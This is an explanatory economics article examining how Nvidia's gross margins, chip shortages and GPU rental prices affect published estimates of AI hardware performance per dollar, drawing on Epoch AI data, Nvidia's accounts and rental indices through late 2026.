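# Do Nvidia's pricing power and GPU rental markets distort trends in AI hardware price-performance?

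## What does performance per dollar measure, and whose price goes into it?

The price-performance of AI hardware is the amount of computing performance that a dollar buys. AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia calls its chips graphics processing units (GPUs), after the product they descend from. Their prices have risen with each generation, but their performance has risen faster, so computation has become cheaper.

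Forecasts of AI progress rely on that decline. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The ratio, about 1.4 a year, is roughly the contribution of cheaper computation. Spending cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, and once it levels off, computation grows only as fast as the amount a dollar buys. Published estimates of that rate include 32% and 49% a year. Over ten years, a fixed budget would buy 16 times as much computation at the lower rate and 54 times as much at the higher one.

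Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also depend on the rate of improvement in hardware price-performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, through a mix of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, a researcher has to divide out the hardware gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a hardware-adjusted algorithmic rate of 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). If hardware improved by a factor of 1.5 a year but the researcher assumed 1.3, the algorithmic factor would come out 15% too high.

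Economists also use performance per dollar. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) include the cost of leading GPUs per unit of computing power among their indicators of AI's economic effects. They caution that the prices firms pay to use AI include the provider's markup. GPU prices also include a large markup.

### Peak performance and four prices

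Performance in this ratio nearly always means peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications, that a chip can do each second according to its specification sheet. One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s. Chips run slower than their peak on real work. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that Nvidia's peak figures assume a clock speed the chip can hold only briefly before power and heat force it to slow down.

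Peak FLOP/s also leaves out memory, which must supply data before the chip can work on it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 5% to 8% a year between 2007 and 2025, far more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. Leaving out memory can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that counts memory and chip-to-chip communication, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

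A chip has several theoretical peak speeds because the peak depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second.

The denominator, price, is harder to define. A list price is what a seller posts, and a transaction price is what a buyer pays after discounts, premiums and bundling. Nvidia usually announces no list price for its best chips, corporate customers negotiate bulk deals, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion". Researchers therefore use what prices they can find. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, the dataset behind several of the trends below, takes release prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives.

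Procurement cost is what a company that designs its own chips, such as Google, pays its manufacturing partners. It includes the partners' margin but no margin for the designer. A rental price is the charge for using one GPU for one hour. It has to cover the chip, electricity, buildings and the cloud company's margin. It can change from week to week, whereas a buyer pays the purchase price once for years of use.

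Researchers also disagree about which hardware the price should cover and how to treat inflation. For an older series on leading data-center chips, Epoch AI divided the price of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the server and its interconnect. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses GPU purchase prices and leaves out running costs. It adjusts the purchase prices for US consumer price inflation because no comprehensive index exists for AI-specific goods, and consumer prices at least reflect what else the money could have bought. Adjusting for inflation raises the prices of older chips when expressed in today's dollars, so it adds roughly the inflation rate to measured growth in performance per dollar.

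### What a margin does to the trend

Suppose a chip costs C to make and its seller earns a gross margin m, the share of the price left after that direct cost. Then m = (P − C) / P, where P is the price, and rearranging gives

P = C / (1 − m)

If the chip's performance is F, performance per dollar is

F / P = (F / C) × (1 − m)

The buyer's performance per dollar equals performance per dollar of production cost multiplied by (1 − m), where m is the seller's margin as a fraction of the sale price. At a margin of 75%, which is close to Nvidia's recent figure, a chip that costs $7,500 to make sells for $30,000, so the buyer's performance per dollar is a quarter of the maker's.

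A margin affects the growth rate of performance per dollar only when the margin changes. If m stays at 75%, performance per dollar is always a quarter of what it would be if chips sold at cost, but it grows at the same rate. If m falls from 75% to 50%, the $30,000 chip sells for $15,000 and its performance per dollar doubles once. If that fall took five years, it would add a factor of 1.15 a year, enough to turn a trend of 32% into one of 52%. In the sixth year, with the margin steady again, growth would return to 32%, and a forecast based on the faster rate would be too high by a widening amount.

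Performance per dollar is more sensitive to changes in the seller's margin when that margin is high. Cutting the margin from 75% to 70% raises performance per dollar by 20%, while cutting it from 30% to 25% would raise it by 7%. A seller that starts at 75% can raise performance per dollar at most fourfold by giving up its entire margin.

C also includes the margins of the companies that fabricate the chip and supply its memory, so it is not a pure engineering cost. The same identity applies to each of those companies. The algebra is the same whether m is high because of market power (buyers lack good substitutes) or scarcity rent (supply cannot grow fast enough), but the two differ in how long they are likely to last.

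### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

The most direct current estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calculated what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter,

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

with both sums running over 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. A chip therefore counts in proportion to the money that buyers spent on it. Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the number format. Half the bits times twice the operations gives the same product, so a chip gains nothing from a plain halving of precision.

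A log-linear fit to the 12 quarters shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year after inflation, or doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% for the annual rate. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Blackwell replaced Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100. Blackwell chips account for a fifth of the spending in Epoch AI's table in the last quarter of 2024 and almost four fifths a year later. Because the period includes only one change of generation, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. Average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, which is 40% a year, nine percentage points below the fitted rate.

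Prices hardly change in this series because Epoch AI gives most chips a single representative price for their whole lifetime. It bases that price on reported transactions, executives' statements and order values from around the time of volume shipment. The exception is the H100, which Epoch AI pools with the later H200 and prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, with each cut taking effect in January. On these assumptions, the H100's performance per dollar improves by 25% over the three years. The price cuts account for an improvement of about 15%, and adjusting for inflation accounts for the rest.

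Nearly all of the 49% therefore comes from spending shifting between chips whose performance per dollar is held fixed. If the H100's performance per dollar at its 2025 price is set to 1, the two Blackwell products, GB200 and GB300, come to about 1.7 and 2.3. The series would not have changed if Nvidia had raised the price of a GB200 by a fifth in mid-2025, or if buyers short of chips had paid a premium. Apart from the assumed steps in the H100's price, a change in margin can affect the series only when a new chip arrives with a new price.

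The average also depends on the mix of chips sold. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Excluding it raises the average for the first quarter of 2025 by 9%. H20 sales had almost stopped by the end of that year, so part of the measured improvement comes from the H20 dropping out of the average. Google's and Amazon's chips raise the average, partly because Epoch AI prices them at procurement cost.

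### Release prices and the longer run

Over a longer period, Epoch AI's overview reports slower progress, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a similar doubling time of 2.46 years for all GPUs, but 2.07 years for those that researchers used in machine learning. The second figure equals 40% a year, so the selection of chips alone changed the annual rate by seven or eight percentage points.

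Del Sozzo and colleagues narrowed the selection further, to 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, and fitted exponential trends to their peak performance and release prices. At FP16, performance grew 62% a year and prices grew 15%, while performance per dollar grew 41%. At FP32, performance per dollar grew 31% a year. Both performance-per-dollar rates rise by eight or nine percentage points if one counts sparsity, a hardware feature that doubles peak speed when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern. The paper uses nominal dollars, so adjusting for inflation would raise the rates by a couple of points.

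The paper argues that Epoch AI's earlier studies gave too much weight to seldom-used devices, which seems right for a trend meant to describe what AI companies face. But its own regression has a milder version of the same problem, because it weights every GPU equally, whether it sold thousands of units or millions. The per-dollar analysis also leaves out about a third of the GPUs because they lacked reliable prices, and it is hard to say which way that shifts the result.

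Release prices also omit any change in a chip's price after launch, which is the main gap in Epoch AI's series too. They can't explain the 15% annual rise either, because they don't separate C from the margin. Newer GPUs have costlier memory and more silicon, which raises C, but a wider margin would also raise the price.

### How precision changes the rate

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast GPU prices in *To Store or To Regenerate?* to compare the cost of storing AI-generated images with that of generating them again. They fitted Epoch AI's hardware data in two ways. The price of a TFLOP/s fell 30% a year when they used each GPU's FP16 speed, and 41% when they used its speed at the lowest precision its tensor cores (units for matrix arithmetic) support. Performance per dollar therefore grew 43% a year by the first measure and 69% by the second. Over five years, those rates compound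 to sixfold and fourteenfold improvements. Zheng and colleagues adopted the FP16 rate as the more conservative.

| Estimate | Chips | Price | Performance measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, spending-weighted | 24 chips, sales of 2023–2025 | Mostly one price per chip, 2025 dollars | Peak operations × bits | 49% |
| Epoch AI, long run | Chip generations since the early 2010s | Release price | Peak performance | 32% |
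| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | Release price, nominal | FP16 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | Same | FP32 | 31% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-center GPUs | Epoch AI's price data | FP16 | 43% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same | Same | Lowest supported precision | 69% |

Lower precision saves money for anyone whose model tolerates it, but it is a poor basis for extrapolation because the number of bits can't keep shrinking. Common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and according to Epoch AI's overview there is little or no room below that. Del Sozzo and colleagues raise the same objection to "Huang's law", a claim named after Nvidia's chief executive that AI computing per chip rose a thousandfold in eight years. That figure compares a 2016 chip at FP16 with a 2024 chip at FP4 using sparsity. At FP16 without sparsity, the gain is about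 118-fold, or 82% a year rather than the 138% implied by a thousandfold gain.

Epoch AI's multiplication by bit width removes most of this effect, but apparently not all of it. Nvidia's B300, the stand-alone relative of the GB300, runs 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual two, so it scores about 55% higher at four bits than at eight. Epoch AI credits the GB300 with roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. Only the four-bit score comes near that ratio; the eight-bit score would make it about 120. A rough recalculation from the published table suggests that scoring the GB300 at eight bits would lower the end-to-end growth of the spending-weighted series from 40% a year to about 30%.

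So some of the spread among the estimates does not come from markets. Epoch AI's fitted rate in nominal dollars is 45%, only a few points from the FP16 results of Del Sozzo and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues. It is further from the long-run rate of 32%. Margins alone could explain that gap only if (1 − m) had grown by 40% between early 2023 and late 2025, for example through a fall in the average margin from 75% to 65%. A fall that large would be visible in Nvidia's accounts.

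## How much of the price is Nvidia's margin, and has it changed the trend?

Nvidia's accounts show no such fall. Its gross margin was 74.6% in the quarter ended October 2024 and 74.8% two years later. The margin had risen steeply before October 2024, which slowed the growth of performance per dollar. But the company-wide figure covers much besides GPUs, and estimates for individual chips are consistent with larger changes in margin.

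### What a B200 costs to make

The B200 is a Blackwell-generation data-center GPU. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down its production cost as follows, where the last component is the remainder.

| Component | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 GB | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
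| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The logic dies do the arithmetic that peak FLOP/s measures, yet they cost less than a third as much as the memory. Packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit, and if a package fails its test, the parts inside are lost. Epoch AI assumes 65% to 95% of packages work, so the loss per good chip could be from $420 to $1,700.

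The selling price is at least as uncertain as the cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, Nvidia's chief executive gave a range of $30,000 to $40,000 and later clarified that prices would vary, because the company prefers to sell whole systems. The margin on the chip is 79% at $30,000, 82% at the midpoint, and 84% at $40,000.

Nvidia's margin on the products it ships is probably lower than its margin on the chip alone, because most Blackwell revenue comes from boards and trays that combine the GPU with other components, which likely carry lower margins. If every $35,000 chip came with about $3,100 of parts sold at cost, the margin on the bundle would be 75%, the same as the company's overall margin.

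Epoch AI's estimate also excludes software, networking and, above all, research and development. Huang put the cost of developing Nvidia's modern GPU designs at more than $10 billion. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units that Epoch AI assumes in its packaging estimate, $10 billion is a little over $2,000 a chip. Including this cost would lower the margin at a price of $35,000 from 82% to about 76%.

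### The margin in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia does not report a gross margin for its data-center business, so the company-wide margin has to serve as a proxy. It is a fairly good proxy now. Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data-center products made up about 93% of sales in the quarter ended October 2026. The proxy is much weaker for fiscal 2022, when gaming brought in more revenue than data centers. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January of the year they are named after.

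The first three figures below come from Nvidia's annual reports. The later ones come from the results for earlier quarters in Nvidia (2025) and Nvidia (2026), and from Nvidia's November 2026 release.

| Period | Gross margin | Direct cost per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 64.9% | $35.10 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 56.9% | $43.10 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 72.7% | $27.30 |
| Fiscal 2025, first nine months | 75.8% | $24.20 |
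| Fiscal 2026, first nine months | 69.3% | $30.70 |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% | $26.60 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 74.9% | $25.10 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% | $25.00 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | $25.20 |
| Quarter to January 2027, guidance | 71–72% | $28–29 |

Two of the low figures mostly reflect accounting charges rather than cheaper chips. In fiscal 2023, write-downs of unsold inventory reduced the margin. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, its less powerful chip for China. Without that charge, the nine-month margin for fiscal 2026 would have been about 72%.

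### What the rise did to performance per dollar

A rise in Nvidia's margin from 65% to 75%, close to what happened between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, would cause a one-time loss of 29% in buyers' performance per dollar, because performance per dollar is proportional to one minus the margin (0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71). Spread over four years, that loss is about 8% a year. If buyers saw performance per dollar grow 32% a year during such a period, it would have grown about 44% a year at a constant margin.

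The figures in Nvidia's filings give a slightly smaller effect. From fiscal 2022 to the quarter ended October 2026, one minus the margin fell 28%, from 0.351 to 0.252. The midpoints of the two periods are just over five years apart, so the drag was about 6% a year. Starting from fiscal 2023 would double the drag to 12% a year, but only because the write-downs made that year's margin so low.

Even a drag of 6% a year may be an overestimate, because Nvidia's data-center chips could well have had a higher margin than the company average in fiscal 2022. If their margin was already 70%, the drag would be between 3% and 4% a year.

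Almost all of the rise in margin had happened by the end of fiscal 2024, which roughly matches calendar 2023. Between that year and the quarter ended October 2025, the change in margin reduced performance per dollar by only about 1% a year. That period covers most of Epoch AI's spending-weighted series, and the effect is far smaller than the uncertainty in the series' growth rate. Measured by the company margin, Nvidia's pricing slowed the trend for a few years and has barely affected it since.

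### The H100 shortage

Comparing individual chips instead suggests that Nvidia's margin fell over the same years. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that an H100 costs about $3,100 to produce and a B200 about $6,000. Epoch AI's series lists the H100 at $30,000 in 2023. At a B200 price of $35,000, production cost nearly doubled between the two chips while the price rose by a sixth. The implied margin fell from 90% to 83%, which made performance per dollar about 1.7 times what it would have been had the margin stayed at 90%.

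That would be most of the gain between the two generations. In Epoch AI's series, a GB200 offers about twice the performance per dollar that an H100 did at its 2023 price. The factor is sensitive to the prices used, though, and drops to about 1.3 with the H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 and the B200 at $40,000.

Some evidence suggests that Nvidia priced Blackwell low relative to its cost. Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024), in *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, put the H100's gross margin above 85% and joked that the B in the Blackwell chips' names stood for "Benevolence", because the pricing would surprise many people. But a drop in gross margin from 90% to 83% on Nvidia's main product should have been visible in the company's overall margin, and it wasn't.

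Part of the explanation may be that Nvidia never received the full $30,000. The $30,000 to $40,000 that Tom's Hardware reports for an H100 in 2023 is what Nvidia's partners charged at the peak of demand, and they kept some of it. A buyer pays less whichever company cuts its margin, so the supply chain's total margin could have fallen, and lifted the trend, while Nvidia's own held steady.

Nvidia's chips were in short supply in 2023 because TSMC, which manufactures them, had too little advanced packaging capacity. In a shortage, a seller can raise the price until demand falls to match supply, or hold the price down and ration. Under rationing, favored customers pay the seller's price and everyone else waits or pays a reseller more. Where Nvidia rationed, its own price understated how scarce the chips were.

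Epoch AI's series misses both the premium that some buyers paid during the shortage and its later disappearance. The size of the error depends on the premium. A buyer who paid $40,000 for an H100 got 25% less performance per dollar than one who paid $30,000. Once the shortage eased and the premium disappeared, the first buyer's next H100 would have delivered a third more performance per dollar, without any change in Nvidia's price or technology.

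Nvidia was still rationing in 2026. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, Nvidia said that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. If the forecasts were right, about 15% of demand at current prices would go unmet. Customers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so the true shortfall may be smaller.

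Nvidia can collect elsewhere some of what it forgoes on the purchase price. It guarantees some neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) a minimum revenue on part of their capacity, and in return takes a share of their rental revenue above that minimum. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said of this arrangement, "We get paid twice." Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories and backs some of their borrowing. This support works more like a discount. The GPU prices used in the published trends don't reflect either arrangement.

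### Market power or scarcity?

A gross margin of 75% could come from market power, scarcity, or both. A seller with market power can keep its price high even when it could supply more. Scarcity can raise margins even for sellers whose rivals offer much the same product, but only while the shortage lasts. To tell the two apart, we need to see how the price changes as supply grows.

After price increases, Micron's margin on consumer memory is well above Nvidia's margin, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Nvidia counts three major memory suppliers, and their products are far closer substitutes for one another than other AI chips are for Nvidia's. So a shortage can evidently produce a margin that high without a unique product, although with only three major suppliers, market power may also contribute.

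A high gross margin can also just cover fixed costs. A company that designs chips and leaves manufacturing to others has low direct costs and large development costs, which aren't subtracted when calculating gross margin. But fixed costs now explain little of Nvidia's margin. Its operating expenses, including research and development, were $9.2 billion in the quarter ended October 2026, or 8% of revenue. After paying them, it kept 67% of revenue as operating income.

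The best evidence for market power is that Nvidia kept its margin while rivals' chips were already on sale. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had "supreme pricing power" because its chips beat every alternative except Google's TPU on performance and total cost of ownership. The evidence for scarcity is Nvidia's own forecasts that supply will remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

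Scarcity rent also doesn't always go to whoever controls the bottleneck. Packaging limited the supply of H100s in 2023, but Epoch AI later estimated that it accounts for only $1,100 of a chip that sells for $30,000 or more. TSMC evidently charged less for its packaging capacity than it was worth to Nvidia's customers, while memory makers have shown less restraint in their pricing.

### Dearer memory and Vera Rubin

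Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027, according to the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Kress had given the same range on the August call and blamed "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She expected the margin to settle at 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, once price increases took effect in the first quarter.

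Buyers gain nothing from this fall in Nvidia's margin. When the margin falls from 75% to 71.5% and prices stay the same, direct cost has risen from $25 to $28.50 per $100 of sales, or by 14%. In the margin identity, one minus the margin rises by 14%, but performance per dollar of production cost falls by just enough to cancel it. Buyers will be worse off once the higher prices arrive, even though Nvidia's margin will still be below its mid-2026 level.

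The B200 estimate shows how strong the effect could be. If the price of the B200's memory doubled, the chip would cost about $10,000 to make, including the more expensive memory lost in failed packages. If Nvidia kept the price at $35,000, its margin would drop from 82% to 71%. If it passed on only the extra cost, the price would rise by about 10%, to $38,700, and the margin would be 74%. To restore its 82% margin, Nvidia would have to charge about $55,000. Buyers would then lose more than a third of their performance per dollar, and most of the price increase would go to Nvidia.

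Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the new pricing to rising costs. Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, began shipping in August 2026 and brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter with substantial sales, close to a fifth of data-center revenue. Blackwood notes that Nvidia did not publish the number of systems or an average price, so extending a spending-weighted series into 2026 requires estimating the price of a product that already has a large weight in it.

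The closest thing to a price is the revenue Nvidia expects per gigawatt of data-center capacity. On its August call, Nvidia gave figures of about $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The increase from Blackwell to Vera Rubin is 60%, so performance per dollar improves only if Vera Rubin delivers more than 1.6 times Blackwell's performance per watt. Part of the increase pays for additional products, since the Vera Rubin figure includes central processors, several kinds of networking and a separate chip for very fast responses.

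Nvidia's performance claims are far above that threshold. It advertises 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell, and a 35-fold reduction in the cost of generating a token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Thirty times the throughput for 1.6 times the money would cut hardware cost per token only about 19-fold, so the two claims probably refer to different workloads or configurations. Both are also about running models rather than peak FLOP/s, and the gain on a typical mix of work is likely to be much smaller. Still, performance per dollar very probably improved with Vera Rubin.

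### What happened with Intel

Economists faced a similar measurement problem with Intel's processors. The official US producer price index for microprocessors fell an average of 38% a year from 2000 to 2009, but only 4% a year from 2010 to 2014. Taken at face value, the slowdown meant that progress in chips had nearly stopped.

Intel had changed how it set prices. Until about 2009, it cut the list prices of older processors whenever better ones came out. After that, it usually left the list prices of existing chips unchanged. The index followed each product's price over time, so it captured improvements in technology only through those cuts. Once the cuts became rare, the index showed almost no change, even though new chips still offered more for the money.

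Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2018) got around this with a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on a product's characteristics and what remains for the passage of time. In its simplest form, for two neighboring years,

log(price) = a + Δ × (1 if second year, 0 if first) + b × log(performance) + error

and the quality-adjusted price change is e^Δ − 1. They used only prices from a chip's first year on the market, because Intel gave selected customers growing discounts on older models and its posted prices did not reflect them. Their preferred estimate was a fall of 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, equivalent to performance per dollar growing 72% a year.

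The figure depends heavily on the definition of performance. A replication with public Intel data gives a fall of 45% a year when the benchmark tests a single processor core, and 30% when it tests all cores. With nine characteristics in the regression, including power consumption and memory cache, the fall shrinks to 9%. Hedonic models have since entered the official index, and in 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics refined their formula, as its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* explains.

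Margins also complicated Intel's price record. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel attributed part of the earlier swings in how fast chip prices fell to changing margins rather than technology.

Epoch AI's series avoids the main fault of the old Intel index because it compares new chips with old ones directly. Like that index, though, it can miss price changes after launch, a problem Byrne, Oliner and Sichel worked around. Intel's hidden changes were discounts, but Nvidia's could be increases or decreases, depending on how short supply is. Peak FLOP/s per dollar also relies on a single characteristic, as the single-benchmark regression does.

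## What do rental prices show that purchase prices hide?

Rents reflect the shortages and gluts that purchase-based series mostly leave out. An hour on an H100 also delivers the same peak arithmetic whether the chip is new or three years old, so unlike used-hardware prices, rents don't mix the effects of age and market conditions. But rent also pays for much more than the chip.

### What the rent must cover

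The owner of a GPU breaks even when the rent per GPU-hour is

rent = (loss of value + interest + power + operations) / (8,760 × u)

where the costs are yearly, operations means running the data center, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and u is the share of those hours that customers rent.

Suppose an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server, network and installation, and customers rent it 80% of the time, or 7,008 hours a year. If its value falls to zero in a straight line over four years, the owner loses $10,000 a year, or $1.43 per rented hour. If the decline takes six years, the loss is $0.95 per rented hour. Idle time matters about as much as lifespan. If customers rent the GPU only 50% of the time, the four-year figure rises to $2.28.

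Interest rates vary widely between owners. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that sell access to the same Nvidia chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. Repaying the $40,000 with interest in four equal yearly installments costs $1.69 per rented hour at 7% and $2.00 at 15%. Electricity adds less, about $0.14 per rented hour if the GPU and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts around the clock at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

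Straight-line depreciation doesn't account for competition from better chips. If performance per dollar on new chips grows 32% a year, a rival with new chips can offer the same computation for 24% less a year from now, and the H100's owner has to match that price. Four years of rent falling at that rate bring in only 2.77 times the first year's income. To recover $40,000 before interest, the owner needs a first-year rent of $2.06 an hour, rather than the $1.43 implied by straight-line depreciation. If the owner expects growth of 49% a year, the required rent is $2.35. At a given purchase price, faster expected progress makes computing more expensive to rent today.

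Before buying a chip, an owner needs to expect enough rent to cover its full cost, including the purchase price. Afterwards the purchase price is sunk, and any rent above the cost of power and operations is better than leaving the chip idle. Rents can therefore fall well below full cost when there is a glut. During a shortage, cost doesn't limit how high rents can rise until more chips arrive.

### From shortage to glut and back

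The most detailed public history of H100 rents comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices hit a low of $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. The price table published with the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to 2023. The composite combines market listings with contract surveys, and the ranges below cover the middle half of prices.

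| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
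| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint price for one-year contracts fell 44% from the first half of 2023 to October 2025. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to competition. Cloud companies had plenty of GPUs to rent out, demand was only beginning to accelerate, and everyone expected Blackwell to push Hopper rents down further, so owners preferred to fill their machines at a low price while they could.

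Demand then grew faster than they expected. In late 2025, customers running open-weight models, which anyone can download, rented H100s that Blackwell was supposed to make obsolete. AI agents added to demand in early 2026, and AI developer Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a quarter. Supply also tightened after memory prices surged in January. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. By March, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any term, and some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rates of two or three years earlier.

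Both parts of this explanation are plausible. Higher memory prices did not change the cost of H100s already in data centers, so they could raise H100 rents only indirectly, by limiting the supply of competing new servers.

Silicon Data, a second data seller, reported the same reversal. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, its chief executive says rents fell across all chips in 2025, then rose 15% to 20% from January 2026 for on-demand GPUs at neoclouds. Rents for the A100, a chip from 2020, also rose.

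### The first cuts of late 2026

GPU rents kept rising for most of 2026. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item citing Silicon Data, reports that B200 spot rents rose 28% from May to November. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. The smaller rises for longer terms suggest that buyers and sellers expected the shortage to ease. By November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), renting an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, an H200 $6.88 and a B200 $9.52.

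In the same week, news outlets reported that SpaceX, which rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic and Google, had cut its Blackwell rents, based on a note SemiAnalysis sent to clients on November 24 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). SpaceX had lowered its rent for smaller Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, about what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market rate at the time.

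In early December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% in a month, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The firm attributes the fall to increased supply. For most of 2026, owners had committed nearly all new chips to contracts of up to five years, so the few shorter deals had distorted prices. Now more than 600 megawatts is coming from an Nvidia program with neoclouds, SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, and new US export rules have forced owners to find new tenants for about 300 megawatts.

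Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were still rising steeply for large, tightly connected clusters and falling only for those below about 5,000 GPUs. He has a reason to say so because he rents out GPUs, though he was also looking for GB300s to rent. Brokers were more pessimistic in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, while staff at Silicon Data and the index company Ornn said in Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, that they saw no lasting drop in demand. One month of lower rents is too little evidence to show whether demand has fallen for long.

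### What rents do to FLOP per dollar

At its FP16 peak of about 990 TFLOP/s, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. When the rental price rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour over five months, the most a dollar could buy fell 28%, from 2.1 × 10¹⁸ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with no change in technology. Epoch AI's purchase-based series, which ends in December 2025, shows only declines in the H100's price.

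The choice of end date can change a rental trend substantially. One-year contract prices imply that FLOP per dollar on an H100 grew 32% a year, before adjusting for inflation, from the second half of 2023 to October 2025, but only 10% a year if the period runs to March 2026. The 32% rate happens to equal Epoch AI's long-run rate for purchase prices. Some agreement makes sense, because in a well-supplied market the rent on an old chip has to fall roughly as fast as new chips improve. But GPUs were in short supply in 2023, so part of the 32% growth came from the shortage ending.

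Nvidia's margin can't explain the reversal. It rose by 1.5 percentage points between the quarters ending in October 2025 and April 2026, which is equivalent to a 6% price increase if costs were unchanged. H100 rents rose 38% over roughly the same months, and owners had bought most of those chips long before.

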